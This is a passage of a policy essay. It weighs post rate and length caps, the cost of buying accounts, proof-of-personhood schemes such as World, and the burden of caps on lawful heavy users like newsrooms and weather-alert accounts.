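A length limit alone cannot control volume, because software can split a long text into many posts. An account's maximum daily output is the post length limit multiplied by the number of posts allowed. On X, a non-paying account limited to 280 characters per post and 2,400 posts a day could publish 672,000 characters, or roughly 110,000 words, the length of a novel. A limit of 50 posts a day would allow about 2,300 words, and a limit of ten would allow about 470.

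A rate limit also needs a length limit, since otherwise people can put more into each message. For example, a limit of two scientific papers a month removes the benefit of dividing one study into several thin "salami" papers, which arXiv has complained about. But it may also lead an author to merge three ordinary papers into one very long one, which takes a moderator longer to check.

Length limits have uses besides reducing volume. Short messages are quicker to read and skip, and the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaded people less when it wrote shorter, slower replies. But short texts are also hard to watermark or detect, so length limits make machine-written posts harder to identify.

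### The price of another account

A cap on each account raises the cost of flooding only if new accounts are expensive. Suppose an operator buys accounts, uses each one up to the cap every day, and replaces it when the platform removes it. Then:

cost per message = account price / (daily cap × days before removal)

If accounts cost $1 each and last ten days before removal, a cap of 50 posts a day puts the cost per message at $1 / (50 × 10), or 0.2 cents. Cutting the cap to five raises the cost to 2 cents. The table shows how other changes compare.

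| Account price | Daily cap | Days before removal | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 cents |
| $1 | 5 | 10 | 2 cents |
| $1 | 5 | 1 | 20 cents |
| $1 | 5 | 100 | 0.2 cents |
| $0.10 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 cents |
| $30 | 5 | 10 | 60 cents |

The organiser who wants 40,000 posts a day about the ballot measure needs 800 accounts under a cap of 50 and must replace 80 of them a day, which costs $80. Under a cap of five, the organiser needs 8,000 accounts, and the cost rises to $800 a day, or $24,000 for a month's campaign. That might deter a hobbyist, but it works out to two cents a post, and the industry group in the net neutrality case paid about fifty cents for each fake comment. The lower cap also makes the campaign look ten times more popular, because its posts appear to come from 8,000 voters instead of 800.

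A lower cap can also make automated accounts harder to detect. An account that posts five times a day looks more like a person's than one that posts 50 times, so the platform may take longer to find it. If the account survives for 100 days instead of ten, the cost per message falls back to 0.2 cents, and the platform has gained nothing from a cap that still restricts everyone else.

Accounts can cost much less than $1. In 2025 University of Cambridge researchers who tracked sellers of the text-message checks that platforms use to verify new accounts found an average price of about ten cents for X. At that price, evading a cap of five costs about the same as evading a cap of 50 with dollar accounts. X tried to raise the price in October 2023 by charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines about $1 a year to post. That charge would cover only the second row of the table, and one high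 enough to stop a funded campaign would also exclude many poor users.

### One account per person

Proof of personhood instead makes accounts scarce. If each person can hold only one, the organiser who needs 8,000 accounts has to find 8,000 people willing to lend theirs. When the platform removes an account, it can also stop the same person from opening another, so the organiser can't simply buy a replacement.

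The strongest current systems check people once and then keep their identity out of later transactions. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, photographs a person's irises with a device called an Orb, converts the images into a code, and compares it with existing codes to check that the person has not already enrolled. The person's phone then holds a secret key. When a website requests proof, the phone uses a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that its key belongs to an enrolled person without revealing anything else. It also produces a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other site. The site can therefore count one person's posts without learning a name, and two sites cannot match their records.

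The EU's 2024 law on digital identity gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital wallet, which lets them prove facts about themselves and use pseudonyms. Many simpler checks are weaker. When Reddit asks for a passkey or Face ID, it confirms only that someone is holding a device, and one person may own several. arXiv relies on endorsements from other authors instead of a device check. This makes a new identity much harder to get than a $1 account, but a paper mill with one real author can ask that author to endorse others.

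Users of these schemes give up some privacy. A person can change a stolen password but not an iris, so they have to trust World to delete the images and protect the codes. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered the project to stop collecting biometric data, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data. A state wallet's pseudonyms protect a dissident only if the government that issued the wallet cannot trace them.

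Requiring verification would also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and many others live far from an Orb or do not own a suitable phone. A platform could exclude fewer of them by letting unverified people post under a much lower cap, but someone running many cheap accounts could then still get around the limit to some extent.

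Proof of personhood also cannot stop people from renting out their identities. In 2023 the cryptocurrency press described sellers in Cambodia and Kenya offering verified World accounts for as little as $30. At that price, an account capped at five posts a day and used for ten days would cost 60 cents per message, more than the industry group paid for a fake comment in 2017. The expense is a real obstacle, but a rich campaign could afford it.

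A wrongly banned person would also have no second account to use. The more closely accounts are tied to individual people, the more a platform needs a working appeal process. Most platforms do not yet have one for AI labels.

### Lawful speakers over the limit

A strict cap restricts many more human users than a high cap, which affects only a small group of heavy users. On arXiv, a mathematician who finishes a third paper in a month must wait until the next month to submit it. That delay of up to a month can decide who gets the credit when several groups are pursuing the same result.

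Newsrooms and other shared accounts reach a cap sooner because several people draw on one allowance. Fifteen reporters covering an election through one account with a limit of 50 posts get about three each. A charity's volunteers or a family shop have the same problem. Proof of personhood could give each reporter a separate allowance, but readers want the news from one place, so the platform would have to let the newspaper pool its staff's allowances. A bot operator who had rented 15 identities would ask for the same arrangement.

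Volume caps pose the greatest risk to emergency accounts. When Twitter restricted free automated posting in April 2023, some US National Weather Service accounts warned followers that they could no longer post every automated storm warning. Forecasters could type each warning by hand, but that would delay it by minutes. Twitter restored free access for government alert accounts a few weeks later.

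Amazon allows exceptions on request, which helps a publisher who expects a busy week but not someone who reaches the limit at midnight in an emergency. A platform could instead let any account exceed its cap for a day or two and review the posts afterwards. The organiser's 8,000 accounts would use that allowance too, but each could do so only once before the platform reviewed its posts.
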